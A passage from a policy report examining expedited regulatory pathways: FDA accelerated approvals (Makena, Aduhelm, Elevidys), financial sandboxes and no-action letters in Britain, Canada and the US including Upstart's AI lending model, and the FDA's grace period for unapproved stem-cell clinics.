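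Under the law, the FDA "may" withdraw approval when a confirmatory trial fails, so even after the agency had proved its case, Witten had to consider reasons for keeping Makena on the market. The most persuasive was need, because Makena was the only approved treatment to prevent early birth, which affects Black women disproportionately. Some patients testified that it had helped them. "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work," Ellenberg told the hearing. Others objected that a trial mainly of white women in Europe should not decide what American women could take. The FDA found no effect in either Black or non-Black women in that trial, the larger of the two, and in the earlier one the drug had appeared to work about equally well in both groups.

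Covis also argued that if Makena were withdrawn, women would turn to compounded versions with weaker quality controls. Expedited pathways are usually defended on the same safety grounds, but Covis used the argument to keep a failed product on sale. Witten replied that compounding might fall instead, since demand had already dropped sharply, and that keeping an approval was the wrong way to deal with compounding. Neither had figures to settle the point. If regulators accepted the argument without evidence, they could hardly ever end an approval, because almost any withdrawn product might have an unsupervised substitute.

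The company also did not have to win the dispute to profit from delay. Medicaid alone spent $354.8 million on brand-name Makena in 2019–2021, or about $10 million a month.

A careful withdrawal process can be justified because a negative trial can mislead. Covis cited Iressa, a lung cancer drug that the FDA left on the market after its confirmatory trial failed. Researchers later found that it works in patients whose tumours carry certain mutations, and the FDA approved it again for those patients. A company should be able to contest a withdrawal, but in Makena's case the delay brought patients little benefit. The main finding was public in March 2019, and nothing presented at the hearing changed it.

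### Aduhelm and the power of payers

Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, left the market without the FDA withdrawing its approval. Biogen had run two identical trials to see whether the drug slowed cognitive decline. It stopped both in March 2019 because an independent review found them unlikely to succeed, according to a joint staff report by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees (2022). When the remaining data came in, only one trial showed a benefit.

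When the FDA asked its 11 advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked, ten voted no and one was uncertain. Five said there was strong evidence that the drug affected amyloid plaques (protein deposits in the brain), and six were uncertain. The FDA never asked them whether reducing plaques could justify accelerated approval, but in 2021 it approved the drug on that basis, and three advisers resigned. The agency's own statistical reviewer had also objected, seeing no compelling link between plaques and patients' symptoms.

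Other FDA officials, including the head of the drug centre and the director of its new-drugs office, defended the decision by pointing to the lack of treatments for Alzheimer's and arguing that a confirmatory trial would settle the question. But the FDA gave Biogen nine years to run the trial, according to Citeline's *Biogen Pledges Aduhelm Confirmatory Data By 2026*, so the company could have met its deadline and still sold an unproven drug for most of a decade. Biogen later said it could deliver results by 2026, which makes the original deadline hard to justify.

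The main check came from Medicare, which covers most Alzheimer's patients. In 2022 it limited coverage of Aduhelm to people in certain clinical trials, which in effect restored the evidence requirement that the FDA had postponed. Sales stayed low. In 2024 Biogen stopped selling the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, so that trial will not establish whether the drug helped.

Later research gave some support to the FDA's choice of surrogate by making it more plausible that clearing plaques can help patients. Lecanemab, another plaque-clearing drug, received accelerated approval in January 2023 and regular approval later that year, after a confirmatory trial verified its benefit. The FDA approved a third such drug, donanemab, by the traditional route in 2024. These results do not show that Aduhelm helped patients, and lecanemab's follow-up took only months, which suggests that the FDA could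 have set a much shorter deadline for Aduhelm than nine years.

Payers are an unreliable substitute for a regulator. Private health plans kept covering Makena without restrictions after its confirmatory trial failed, according to Citeline's *Makena's Reimbursement Coverage Remained Unchanged After Confirmatory Trial Failure*. The Tufts researchers who found this suggested that the FDA encouraged it by leaving the drug on the market. Medicaid had less choice, because state programmes must cover nearly all approved drugs, as *Changes in the Use of Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate Injection After Confirmatory Trial Failure* (2022) explains. Medicaid therefore had to keep paying for Makena while it remained approved, whereas Medicare was free to refuse Aduhelm, whose benefit was in doubt.

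### Elevidys and the limits of recall

Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Patients receive it as a single infusion, so withdrawing it can protect future patients but not those already treated. Supervision after approval therefore offers less protection than it does for a drug injected weekly.

The FDA granted Elevidys accelerated approval in 2023, based on a protein that the therapy causes muscles to produce. In 2024 it gave regular approval for patients who could still walk, although the main trial had missed its primary goal, and accelerated approval for those who could not. The deaths that led to restrictions on Elevidys were among patients who could not walk. In June 2025 the agency announced an investigation after two of them died of acute liver failure. Sarepta paused shipments for such patients.

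The dispute came in July, after a patient died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy. On 18 July the FDA announced that it had asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys and that the company had refused. Sarepta agreed to stop a few days later, and before the end of the month the FDA had agreed that shipments could resume for patients who could walk. The agency got its pause through a public request, when the company needed its goodwill for other products. Formal proceedings would have taken much longer. Carpenter's argument that firms want to stay on good terms with their reviewers seems to apply here.

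On 14 November 2025 the FDA (2025) announced a boxed warning about liver injury and limited Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk. It also required Sarepta to study liver injury in 200 patients for a year after treatment, according to HCPLive (2025). The restrictions took about five months from the start of the investigation, compared with more than four years for Makena. Patients on Elevidys had died of a recognisable injury, whereas Makena had failed to show a benefit. Sarepta also submitted the new label, so the FDA avoided a contested withdrawal. Regulators can move quickly when the harm is visible and the company cooperates, but they have neither advantage when a drug simply does not work.

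Eteplirsen, an earlier Sarepta drug for the same disease, shows how an approval can influence later ones even when the confirmatory evidence is missing. The FDA's review team opposed approving it in 2016. The head of the drug centre overruled them, partly because she feared that without approval the company would lack the money to continue its research. HHS OIG found that eight years later the confirmatory trial, originally due to finish in 2021, had still produced no evidence of benefit. Meanwhile, the FDA cited eteplirsen's approval, which it had justified as temporary, as a precedent when it approved three similar drugs. One reviewer doubted the evidence for the drug under review but felt bound by the earlier approvals.

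### What the 2022 law changed

Other drugs had similar delays. RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway* reports that 104 drug applications had incomplete confirmatory trials in the inspector general's 2022 review, and 35 of them had missed at least one planned completion date. Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose trials were overdue. Separate research summarised by HCPLive found that 93% of trials for conditions other than cancer ran late, compared with 46% of cancer trials. Some companies had not enrolled any patients more than a year after approval.

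Congress responded in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The law made three main changes:

- **Earlier trials.** The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. It may also specify enrolment targets, the study protocol and a completion date.
- **Progress reports.** Companies must report on their trials every six months.
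- **Quicker withdrawal.** The FDA must still give notice and its reasons, invite public comment, and offer the company a meeting and a written appeal. It no longer has to hold a hearing like Makena's, and it need not consult advisers again if they have already considered the withdrawal.

The first change addresses the recruitment problem, because if enough patients have joined the trial before the drug goes on sale, approval cannot draw them away. It also lets the FDA use its leverage while the company still has no revenue from the drug.

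The third change did not apply to Makena, because the FDA had already begun proceedings. If it had applied, the agency could probably have avoided much of the two years between its proposal and the hearing, but not the 19 months it took to make the proposal, since the law sets no deadline for starting a withdrawal.

The FDA has since issued two draft guidances on how it plans to use these powers. The first, from December 2024, covers how it will grant and withdraw accelerated approvals. The second, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), followed in January. According to Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025), the agency "generally intends" to require a trial to be under way before approval. Doherty's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for Accelerated Approval Confirmatory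 Clinical Trials* (2025) explains that the FDA will consider the target completion date, the company's progress and whether enrolment has begun. The drafts do not bind the agency, and it may make exceptions.

Congress also created a council of senior FDA officials to keep decisions consistent. It met twice in 2023 and published a one-page report. The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to the council, so that disputed cases like Aduhelm would get a second look. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026.

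It is still unclear whether confirmatory trials now start and finish sooner. Many trials for drugs approved since the reform will not have had time to finish, though start dates should give an earlier signal. Researchers cited by RAPS have called for monitoring to see whether the law reduces delays or the FDA needs more authority. Faster withdrawals alone would not prove that the reform worked, because the time to withdrawal for cancer drugs was already falling before 2022.

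Even after the reform, if a company misses its deadline or its trial fails, the approval continues until the FDA decides to act. An agency with too few staff, or one facing a sympathetic group of patients, can therefore let an unproven drug stay on sale by doing nothing. Under Germany's fast track for health apps, by contrast, a provisional approval can expire by itself.

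## Financial sandboxes and waivers in Britain, Canada and the United States

A regulatory sandbox starts with a limited number of customers and has a planned end, whereas accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug to every eligible patient while it gathers the missing evidence. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, announced the first sandbox in 2015. By 2020 the World Bank counted 73 financial technology sandboxes in 57 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025). Canada and the United States have also granted individual firms waivers, some of which lasted for years.

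### How the British sandbox works

When the sandbox opened in 2016, the FCA took in two cohorts of firms a year, and each test period lasted six months. The *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five conditions for entry. The firm must carry out financial services business in the UK or support another firm that does. Its idea must be genuinely innovative and offer consumers an identifiable benefit. The firm must also need a sandbox test and be ready to run one.

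Each successful applicant gets a case officer, who helps design the test and explains how the rules apply to the product. The FCA can then grant a restricted authorisation, which covers only the activities in the test and caps their volume. It can also waive particular rules, give the firm individual guidance, or issue a letter promising not to take enforcement action.

The FCA has used restricted authorisation most often, because most start-ups in the sandbox have no licence when they apply. They still have to pass a review to get one, though it is scaled to the size of the test. The FCA checks the firm's competence and finances, and sometimes asks for more information than usual because the business is unfamiliar. Many start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance fell short of the initial requirements for an insurer, and their alternative was to act as intermediaries while an established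 insurer carried the risk. A typical firm in the British sandbox therefore gets extra attention and a restricted licence, and most of the rules that protect its customers still apply.

Before the test starts, the FCA and the firm agree on safeguards. Some are standard and others depend on the product:

- Several firms sent money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and back. In many of these tests the FCA made the firm guarantee a full refund if the money went missing.
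- One firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or provide an interest-free loan for 95% of its market value. The FCA required it to hold extra capital to cover those loans.
- Firms offering automated financial advice usually had to have a qualified adviser check what the algorithm recommended. In one test customers received their report at once, with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

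Every firm must also have an exit plan, so that it can stop the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm used its plan in the first year because too few customers signed up. At the end of the test, each firm sends the FCA a report on the results. It can then apply for full authorisation, and most firms that held restricted authorisation went on to get it.

In the first two cohorts, 146 firms applied and the FCA accepted 50. Of these, 41 had tested or were testing when the FCA published its review in October 2017. The other nine never started, some because they could not sign up the partners they needed. Three quarters of the first cohort finished their tests, and about 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch. Around a third had made major changes to their business model first.

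The FCA counts these figures as signs of success, and they suggest that the process is selective and produces results. But they are little help in measuring unsanctioned use, because the FCA's indicators don't count firms that had been trading without permission before they applied. Most of these applicants had good reasons to want legal status anyway, since investors can be reluctant to back a financial start-up that the FCA has not authorised. Without the sandbox, they would probably have applied for full authorisation or never launched, so they count as diverted or added deployments in the break-even test.

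But diversion does little harm when the fast route is this careful. A diverted firm faces a lighter review for a few months, while it has few customers and an official is watching it, and then has to meet the ordinary standard. The British sandbox is weak evidence that expedited pathways either reduce unsanctioned use or damage safety.

### AI in the British sandbox

AI is now the most common technology among firms that approach the FCA for this kind of help. The FCA (2026) reported in November that it featured in 37% of applications, up from 31% in 2025. The figure combines the sandbox with Innovation Pathways, a service that helps firms understand how the rules apply to them, so it does not show how many AI firms are testing on customers. Nearly two thirds of the proposals included a product for the general public.

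The safeguard for automated advice, in which a qualified adviser checks each recommendation, looks well suited to AI. The checks protect the customer and also show how often the system makes mistakes. In one of the early tests, the firm could use the adviser's corrections to adjust its algorithm. The FCA described this method in 2017 but gave no error rates, which another regulator would need to decide when a firm can safely stop checking. That decision gets harder at full scale, where a human check on every answer may cost more than the automation saves.

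### Whether the sandbox helps firms

The best statistical evidence on sandboxes concerns how much money the firms in them raise. It is hard to interpret because the FCA chooses firms that have a new product, a clear benefit and a workable plan. Such firms would probably do better than the average start-up even without further help from the FCA. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of selection from the effect of taking part.

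To account for the FCA's selection of firms, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, mainly compared sandbox firms with one another. The FCA admitted five cohorts between late 2016 and 2019, accepting 118 of 375 applicants. Firms in later cohorts make a better comparison group than ordinary start-ups because they had not yet entered the sandbox when the first cohort did, but the FCA eventually chose them too. The researchers followed 56 firms from 2014 to mid-2019 and adjusted for all firm characteristics that stayed the same over time.

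After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital, or $700,000 at the average deal size. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the 6.1% average. The researchers then matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered, and found nearly the same gain in capital. By early 2022, 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60% of the matched firms.

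Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a different conclusion about the same sandbox. They matched each sandbox firm with a start-up from the same industry and founding year. They found some evidence that sandbox firms did better than their matches, which they call screening, as sandbox firms had more employees and were more likely to raise capital. They found no significant gain after firms entered the sandbox, which they call momentum, on any measure, including assets, staff and fundraising.

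| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in the main funding analysis | 56 | 38 |
| Main comparison | Firms that entered the sandbox later | Similar start-ups that never entered, and the same firms before entry |
| Amount of capital raised after entry | Up about 15% | No significant change |
| Chance of raising any capital after entry | Up by about half | No significant change |

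Part of the disagreement comes from the statistical models. Hellmann and colleagues point out that their rivals let the effect of the sandbox vary with a firm's age, location and chief executive, whereas Hellmann's team only adjusted for such characteristics. Hellmann's team also compared firms within the same industry, without adjusting for each firm's fixed qualities. With only 38 sandbox firms, their study could easily miss a 15% gain, so its result is better read as a failure to confirm the gain than as proof that there was none.

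Timing also weakens the positive result. A start-up might apply to the sandbox just as it is preparing to launch, when it would have looked for money anyway, or put off a funding round until it can tell investors that the FCA has accepted it. Either would produce a jump in funding after entry that the sandbox did not cause, and comparing early cohorts with later ones does not fully remove the problem. The biggest gains came in the first two to four quarters. Cornelli and colleagues interpret this as investors reacting to the FCA's acceptance, but delayed funding rounds would produce much the same pattern. They tested several alternative explanations and still caution that entry was not random.

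The evidence on why firms gained is more useful for policy. The increase was larger for young and small firms, and for money from foreign investors and from investors new to the firm. It was smaller where the chief executive had a background in financial law. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from helping inexperienced firms with the rules and reassuring investors who know little about the firms. A regulator could offer some of that help without letting anyone sell a product early.

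Hellmann and colleagues also found benefits for firms outside the sandbox. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more new companies formed in the same industry within two or three quarters, and more of the industry's existing start-ups raised money about a year later. One plausible reason is that competitors can copy a solution once the FCA has accepted it. For example, an investment platform agreed with the FCA that customers could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. But a growing industry might attract both sandbox applicants and other start-ups, so the sandbox may not have caused these increases. If it does help outsiders, studies that compare sandbox firms with others in the same industry will understate its effect.

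Neither study measures harm to consumers or the amount of unsanctioned activity. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to judge the effect on consumers, and note that the FCA does not insure a sandbox firm's customers against loss. More funding and more new companies mean more products in use, which the break-even test counts as added deployments, but whether that is good depends on how the products affect their buyers. The FCA has since reported that about 71% of past sandbox firms were still active in September 2026. That figure is preliminary and has no comparison group, and a firm can stay in business with a product that serves its customers badly.

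### Allen's case against sandboxes

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, reviewed the first ten years of financial sandboxes and found little evidence that they had helped the public. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Allen argues that the available studies measure how well firms do, and that governments have treated firms' success as if it were the public benefit.

Supporters say that sandboxes teach regulators about new technology, but Allen's first objection is that the participating firms are unrepresentative. Firms join voluntarily, and those that designed their products to comply with the law, or that claim it does not cover them, have no reason to join. Regulators therefore learn about the remaining firms. This seriously weakens the argument that sandboxes reduce unsanctioned use, because the firms that most need supervision are the ones that deny needing permission.

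Allen also expects sandboxes to weaken regulators' independence. A case officer who works closely with a firm gets most of the information about its product from the firm, and may gradually adopt its view of the risks. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which officials put an industry's interests before the public's. It can happen without bribery or bad faith, and is more likely when the technology is hard to understand. A regulator that has publicly chosen a firm also has a stake in its success. Allen warns that officials may become "cheerleaders" for the firms they have admitted, and may hesitate to share unflattering information with other regulators.

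Another objection to sandboxes is their cost. Allen recounts that in 2019 the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance studied the early ones and concluded that sandboxes were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for widening access to financial services. The researchers found that regulators could settle most of firms' questions without a live test, and could often get similar results more cheaply from an innovation office that answers such questions. Almost two thirds of the regulators they interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would take.

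Costs rise further when several countries take part. The Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, opened applications for a cross-border trial in October 2020. Firms had to meet the entry criteria of every country where they wanted to test. Thirty-eight applied to the 23 participating regulators, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network had not run a second round when Allen wrote. Regulators planning joint sandboxes for AI will face the same difficulty, and privacy, competition and consumer agencies may all have a say as well.

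Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor whose case for AI sandboxes Allen quotes at length, argues that legislation is slow to pass and hard to revise, while a regulator can adjust a sandbox quickly as the technology changes. Ringe also argues that a controlled trial can reveal risks before a product reaches the whole market. The FCA's early tests give some support to this, and they showed both problems and savings that an official could not have established by answering questions by email. Firms that sent money through digital currencies found that swings in the currency's value, uncertain completion times and a shortage of exchanges limited the service. One of them moved money from Britain to South Africa in under an hour, at rates 5% to 50% better than the best alternative.

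A small live test can therefore be worth running when nobody knows how a product will behave with real customers, but a firm that only wants to know whether a rule applies to its product needs only guidance. The FCA reports that many sandbox firms used their tests to see whether customers wanted the product and what they would pay. This information is useful to the firm, but it is a weak reason for a regulator to relax protections or spend scarce staff time.

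Allen explains convincingly how firms could capture regulators but does not measure how often they do. The FCA turned away about two thirds of applicants in the first two cohorts and held would-be insurers to the ordinary requirements, which is some evidence of its independence. Capture is a stronger objection to regulators that keep firms on special terms after the trial ends, as the Canadian case shows.

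Allen applies the same criticisms to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and doubts that it is useful enough to justify relaxing the law. The evidence for that doubt dates mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and much of it is outdated because AI systems have become more capable. A separate point has held up better. Financial sandboxes have been most successful at helping firms raise money, which leading AI companies have had no trouble doing, so a sandbox for AI would need some other justification, such as producing better evidence about safety.

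### Canada's temporary terms that stayed

Canada's provincial securities regulators brought online cryptocurrency platforms into sandboxes and wrote special terms for each. These platforms pose an obvious danger to customers, who often leave their money and coins in the platform's care, where its managers may lose or steal them. QuadrigaCX, a Canadian platform, collapsed in 2019, and the much larger FTX collapsed in 2022.

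Douglas Sarro, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, credits the regulators in *Sandbox Fictions* (2025) with reducing the most significant risk, that platforms would steal customers' assets or fail to protect them. This is the kind of gain in consumer protection that the British funding studies could not detect.

The platforms also had a reason to come forward, because Canadian securities law already contained broad prohibitions that covered their business, and a platform without special permission risked breaking the law. Any platform that was already serving Canadians and then accepted the regulators' terms counts as a drawn-in deployment. Sarro's account suggests that a sandbox attracts such firms only if the ordinary rules clearly apply to them, which is why he advises sandbox designers to look first at the law outside the sandbox.

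The regulators did less well at anticipating trouble. Sarro finds that they tended to act either when a risk resembled one they knew from traditional securities, such as the safekeeping of assets, or when customers had already suffered enough harm to draw public attention to the regulators' inaction. A main promise of sandboxes is that close contact with firms will reveal new risks early, but here it mostly did not.

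The special terms also outlasted the trial, because the regulators kept supervising firms through individual waivers after the firms formally left the sandbox. In early 2025, 19 platforms were operating in Canada on that basis. Terms sometimes differed between platforms with no public explanation. In 2023 and 2024 the regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value, even though they had publicly suggested that it violated the terms.

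Allen, drawing on Sarro's research, explains why this happened. At the end of the trial the platforms still could not comply with ordinary securities law, so the regulators had to either continue the exemptions or enforce the law. Enforcement would in effect have closed the platforms, which by then had customers and employees who would lose out. The regulators also wanted to appear friendly to innovation, and Ontario's was legally required to consider it. The FDA was in much the same position with Makena, which would have been easy to refuse at the start but became hard to remove once people relied on it.

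One argument for the waivers is that Canadians would probably have gone on trading cryptocurrency without them, perhaps through foreign platforms with no Canadian supervision, and the waivers did protect their assets. But the regulators had the legal power to stop the platforms, so the waivers have to be compared with enforcement as well as with doing nothing. Nobody has shown how many customers would have followed a banned platform abroad.

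Allen sees the Canadian experience as a reason to be wary of sandboxes in general. Sarro would keep them, but use them to test new ways of meeting the ordinary goals of regulation, including consumer protection, instead of promoting innovation for its own sake. He also asks when regulators should have to replace waivers for single firms with general rules. A deadline for doing so would have helped in Canada, where granting each extension was easier than making a decision that applied to everyone.

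### Upstart's AI lending model

The United States has a similar history with AI. Upstart, an online lending company, uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan and at what price. Its model uses information that traditional lenders tend to leave out, including education and work history. This may help people with short credit records, but it can also disadvantage a legally protected group, because education and employment are not evenly distributed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and Upstart wanted to know whether its model could expose it to a claim under that law.

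In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, adopted a policy on no-action letters, in which a regulator promises not to take legal action over the activities described. The policy was for products that offered consumers a substantial benefit but whose legal position was substantially uncertain. Upstart received the first letter in 2017. CFPB staff said they had no present intention to recommend action against the company under the credit discrimination law, and the CFPB made clear that it was not endorsing Upstart's model.

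In return, Upstart agreed to report on its loan applications, how it decided which to approve, how it would reduce risks to consumers, and whether the model widened access to credit. Upstart had to provide this evidence after deployment, and it did. The CFPB published results in 2019 in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. According to Upstart's website, its model approved 27% more borrowers than a traditional lending model, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower.

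Some groups gained more than others, according to RegReport's *Bureau asserts use of 'alternative data' by one firm reaped benefits* (2019). People with credit scores from 620 to 660, just below the range that lenders prefer, were approved about twice as often. Applicants under 25 were 32% more likely to get a loan, and those with incomes under $50,000 were 13% more likely. The CFPB compared the two models' approval rates and prices for minority, female and older applicants, and found no disparities that called for further analysis under the compliance plan.

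These data are better than most AI deployments produce, and they support the claim that the model widened access to credit. They are limited as evidence of safety because they came from the company, and because approval rates and prices do not show whether borrowers could repay. Comparison with a traditional model is also a modest standard, since a traditional model may disadvantage some groups.

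In November 2020 the CFPB issued Upstart a new three-year letter with wider protection. The bureau now promised not to act against Upstart over discrimination against applicants, or under its powers against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, as the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2022) explains. The CFPB could end the letter if Upstart failed to comply in good faith, if the product did not perform as expected or if the law changed. Even then, Upstart would keep its protection for what it had already done under the letter, unless it had broken the terms. Upstart had to tell the bureau before making any significant change to the model.

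The requirement that the CFPB review and approve model changes led to the early end of Upstart's no-action letter. On 13 April 2022 Upstart notified the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of new variables, and CFPB staff asked for more time to review them, according to JD Supra's *Fintech Legal Report* (2022). Upstart then asked to end the letter early, saying it had to keep its models accurate and up to date during a period of significant economic change, according to Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022). The CFPB agreed on 8 June, eight weeks after the notice, and observed that Upstart could now change its model without the bureau's review and approval.

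The supervision lapsed just when the company wanted to change the product. In most of the medical cases, a company that loses an expedited approval loses the right to sell, but American lenders do not need the CFPB's permission before they use a new model. The letter protected Upstart from enforcement. Without it, Upstart could still lend as it liked, and the CFPB could act afterwards. Conditions on an approval have much less force when the firm can carry on without it.

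Both sides acted reasonably. A lender that cannot adjust its model as the economy changes may misjudge who can repay, and a regulator that has promised not to enforce the law should know what the model now contains. But a letter tied to one version of a model suits software that changes often only if the regulator can review changes quickly. The two sides could have addressed part of the problem by agreeing in advance which changes needed review and how long a review could take.

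### Payactiv and the end of the American programme

Payactiv lets workers draw wages they have already earned before payday. Critics see such services as lending, which would require the provider to disclose costs under the Truth in Lending Act. The CFPB gave Payactiv an approval order under a related policy, its compliance assistance sandbox. The bureau accepted that the service was not credit, because Payactiv did not assess customers' credit risk or require them to pay a fee. As long as Payactiv offered the service on those terms, it would not be liable under the act.

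The Payactiv order gave one company a favourable answer to a question that affected a whole industry. Opponents attacked the order in a letter demanding that the CFPB treat early wage access as credit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The bureau rescinded the order in June 2022, partly because of concerns that Payactiv had implied the CFPB endorsed its product. This supports Allen's worry about official favour, since a small company has good reason to present a narrow legal assurance as a general recommendation, and few customers will notice the difference.

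Changes of government also affected both cases. The CFPB issued more letters and orders after new leaders took over and set up an Office of Innovation, which granted ten in all. Their successors were more sceptical, closing the office in 2022 and letting both policies expire on 30 September of that year. According to ICBA (2022), a trade group for community banks that had supported the policies, the CFPB said that the policies had not advanced innovation that benefits consumers and had failed to meet proper standards of transparency and public participation. State programmes have not made up for the loss of these policies. Arizona's financial sandbox had one participant when Allen was writing, and 13 former participants from the previous five years.

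In January 2025 the CFPB introduced stricter versions of both policies, summarised by the Congressional Research Service. Only new products would qualify, and all applications would be public. When the bureau approved one firm, it would approach the firm's competitors and grant them similar approvals. It would refuse applications from firms that had broken federal consumer finance law in the previous five years. The bureau also responded to what it called "bait-and-switch" tactics, in which a firm negotiated a letter and then materially changed the product. A letter would now end automatically if the product no longer matched its description, unless the firm had obtained an amended letter (CFPB, 2025).

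These rules address several of the criticisms. Offering the same terms to competitors reduces the advantage of being chosen, and public applications make it harder for a firm to exaggerate what it has received. Automatic expiry ends outdated approvals without the regulator having to act, which avoids the difficulty the FDA had with Makena. For an AI lender, though, much would depend on how broadly the letter described the model. If the description were narrow, the company would have to seek an amendment for each significant update and would face the same delay that drove Upstart away.

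On 12 May 2025, after another change of leadership, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both January policies, according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025). The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the bureau described the withdrawal as not necessarily final while it completed a review.

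Ordinary supervision has since become lighter as well. Banks and other consumer lenders are finding it easier to get a passing grade from CFPB examiners, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Adopts 'Lighter Touch' Bank Supervision Amid Funding Battle* (2026). Firms therefore have less reason to ask for no-action letters, even if the bureau revives them, because a company that does not expect enforcement gains little from a promise that the bureau won't enforce the law.

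## Stem-cell clinics: a faster route offered to businesses already outside the rules

By March 2017, more than 700 American clinics were selling stem cell treatments without FDA approval. That November the agency gave such businesses three years, later extended to three and a half, to find out whether they needed approval and, if so, apply for it. Unlike most firms in the British financial sandbox, which were start-ups seeking their first licence, these clinics were already treating patients, so the offer directly tested whether an easier official route draws in businesses operating without approval. Very few clinics came forward, and the total kept growing.

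### What the clinics sold and why much of it needed approval

Stem cells can multiply and develop into other kinds of cell. Doctors have long used those from blood and bone marrow to treat leukaemia, but the clinics advertised stem cells for many other conditions, including arthritis, autism and Alzheimer's disease. One common procedure starts with liposuction. *Ninth Circuit Upholds FDA's Authority to Regulate Stem Cell Clinic Treatments* (Gonzalez, 2024) describes how a group of Californian clinics turned a patient's fat into stromal vascular fraction, a liquid mixture of stem cells, other cells and debris, and then gave it back to the patient by injection, drip or inhalation.

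The FDA regulates human tissue according to risk:

- It does not oversee tissue that a surgeon removes and puts back into the same patient during one operation.
- Tissue that a clinic has barely processed and uses for its ordinary function must meet only the rules against spreading infection, provided it satisfies a few other criteria.
- Most other tissue products count as drugs, biological products or medical devices, and usually need approval before sale.

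Much therefore depends on what counts as a tissue's ordinary function. In its guidance, the FDA uses fat as an example. A surgeon who uses fat to fill out a patient's face or breast relies on the cushioning and support that fat normally provides. Fat does not normally regrow cartilage or treat multiple sclerosis, so a clinic that uses cells from fat for those purposes is not relying on the tissue's ordinary function. On this reasoning, a treatment can need approval even when the cells are the patient's own.

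Clinic owners replied that returning a patient's own cells is the practice of medicine, which the FDA does not regulate, and that their procedures fell under the exception for a single operation. The agency did not clearly assert its authority over the clinics until 2017, according to *U.S. stem cell clinics boomed while FDA paused crackdown* (Perrone, Associated Press, 2021).

### The designation and the grace period

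Congress created a faster route for legitimate developers in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. Its regenerative medicine advanced therapy designation covers cell therapies and engineered tissues (AABB, *CBER Releases Updated RMAT Designation Requests, Approvals and Withdrawals*, 2025). The product must be for a serious condition, and early clinical evidence must suggest that it could meet a need that existing treatments do not. Developers who win the designation get more advice from FDA staff and access to programmes such as priority review and accelerated approval. Peter Marks, then head of the FDA's centre for biological products, stressed that the law had not lowered the standard for safety and effectiveness (Mezher, *CBER Director Focuses on Flexibility to Advance Regenerative Medicines*, 2017).

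However, a clinic could not start with the designation, because the FDA first requires an investigational new drug application, which is a request to test the product on people. The designation speeds up an existing development programme, and most clinics did not have one.

In November 2017, the FDA announced a framework that clarified which products needed approval. To give certain businesses that were breaking the approval and trial requirements time to start complying, it said it would generally not enforce those requirements against them for 36 months. The policy excluded products that raised significant safety concerns, and the agency planned to focus enforcement on riskier methods, such as infusions and injections into the eye. In 2020, it extended the grace period to 31 May 2021 because of the pandemic. From June 2019 to March 2021, it also ran a rapid inquiry service that told businesses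 how the rules applied to their products.

Unlike firms in the British sandbox, clinics did not have to apply for the grace period, limit the number of patients they treated or report results in return. The FDA also offered the clinics time and advice without lowering the amount of evidence they would eventually need.

### Counting the clinics

No government agency counts stem cell clinics. The best figures come from Leigh Turner, a bioethicist, and Paul Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist, who searched for businesses that advertised to patients online. *New paper with Leigh Turner shows huge American stem cell clinic industry* (Knoepfler, 2016) describes their first census, which included only businesses that appeared to have no FDA approval for what they sold. Turner repeated the count alone. *New data on stem cell clinics, INDs, & more* (2021), a post on Knoepfler's blog, The Niche, gives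 two of Turner's interim figures.

| Date of count | Businesses | Clinics |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 351 | 570 |
| March 2017 | 432 | 716 |
| 2019 | 748 | 1,263 |
| March 2021 | 1,480 | 2,754 |

For the last count, *The American stem cell sell in 2021*, Turner (2021) combined repeated web searches with Google Maps and automatic alerts for new businesses, then analysed what each company's website advertised. Bone marrow was the most common source of cells, offered by 671 businesses, followed by the patient's own fat (437) and umbilical cord blood or tissue (350). Another 220 did not identify the kind of cell they sold. About 85% claimed to relieve pain and 47% to treat orthopaedic problems, but 134 advertised treatments for neurological diseases and 23 marketed treatments for children. Only 56 listed prices, with a median of $4,000 and a maximum of $28,000.

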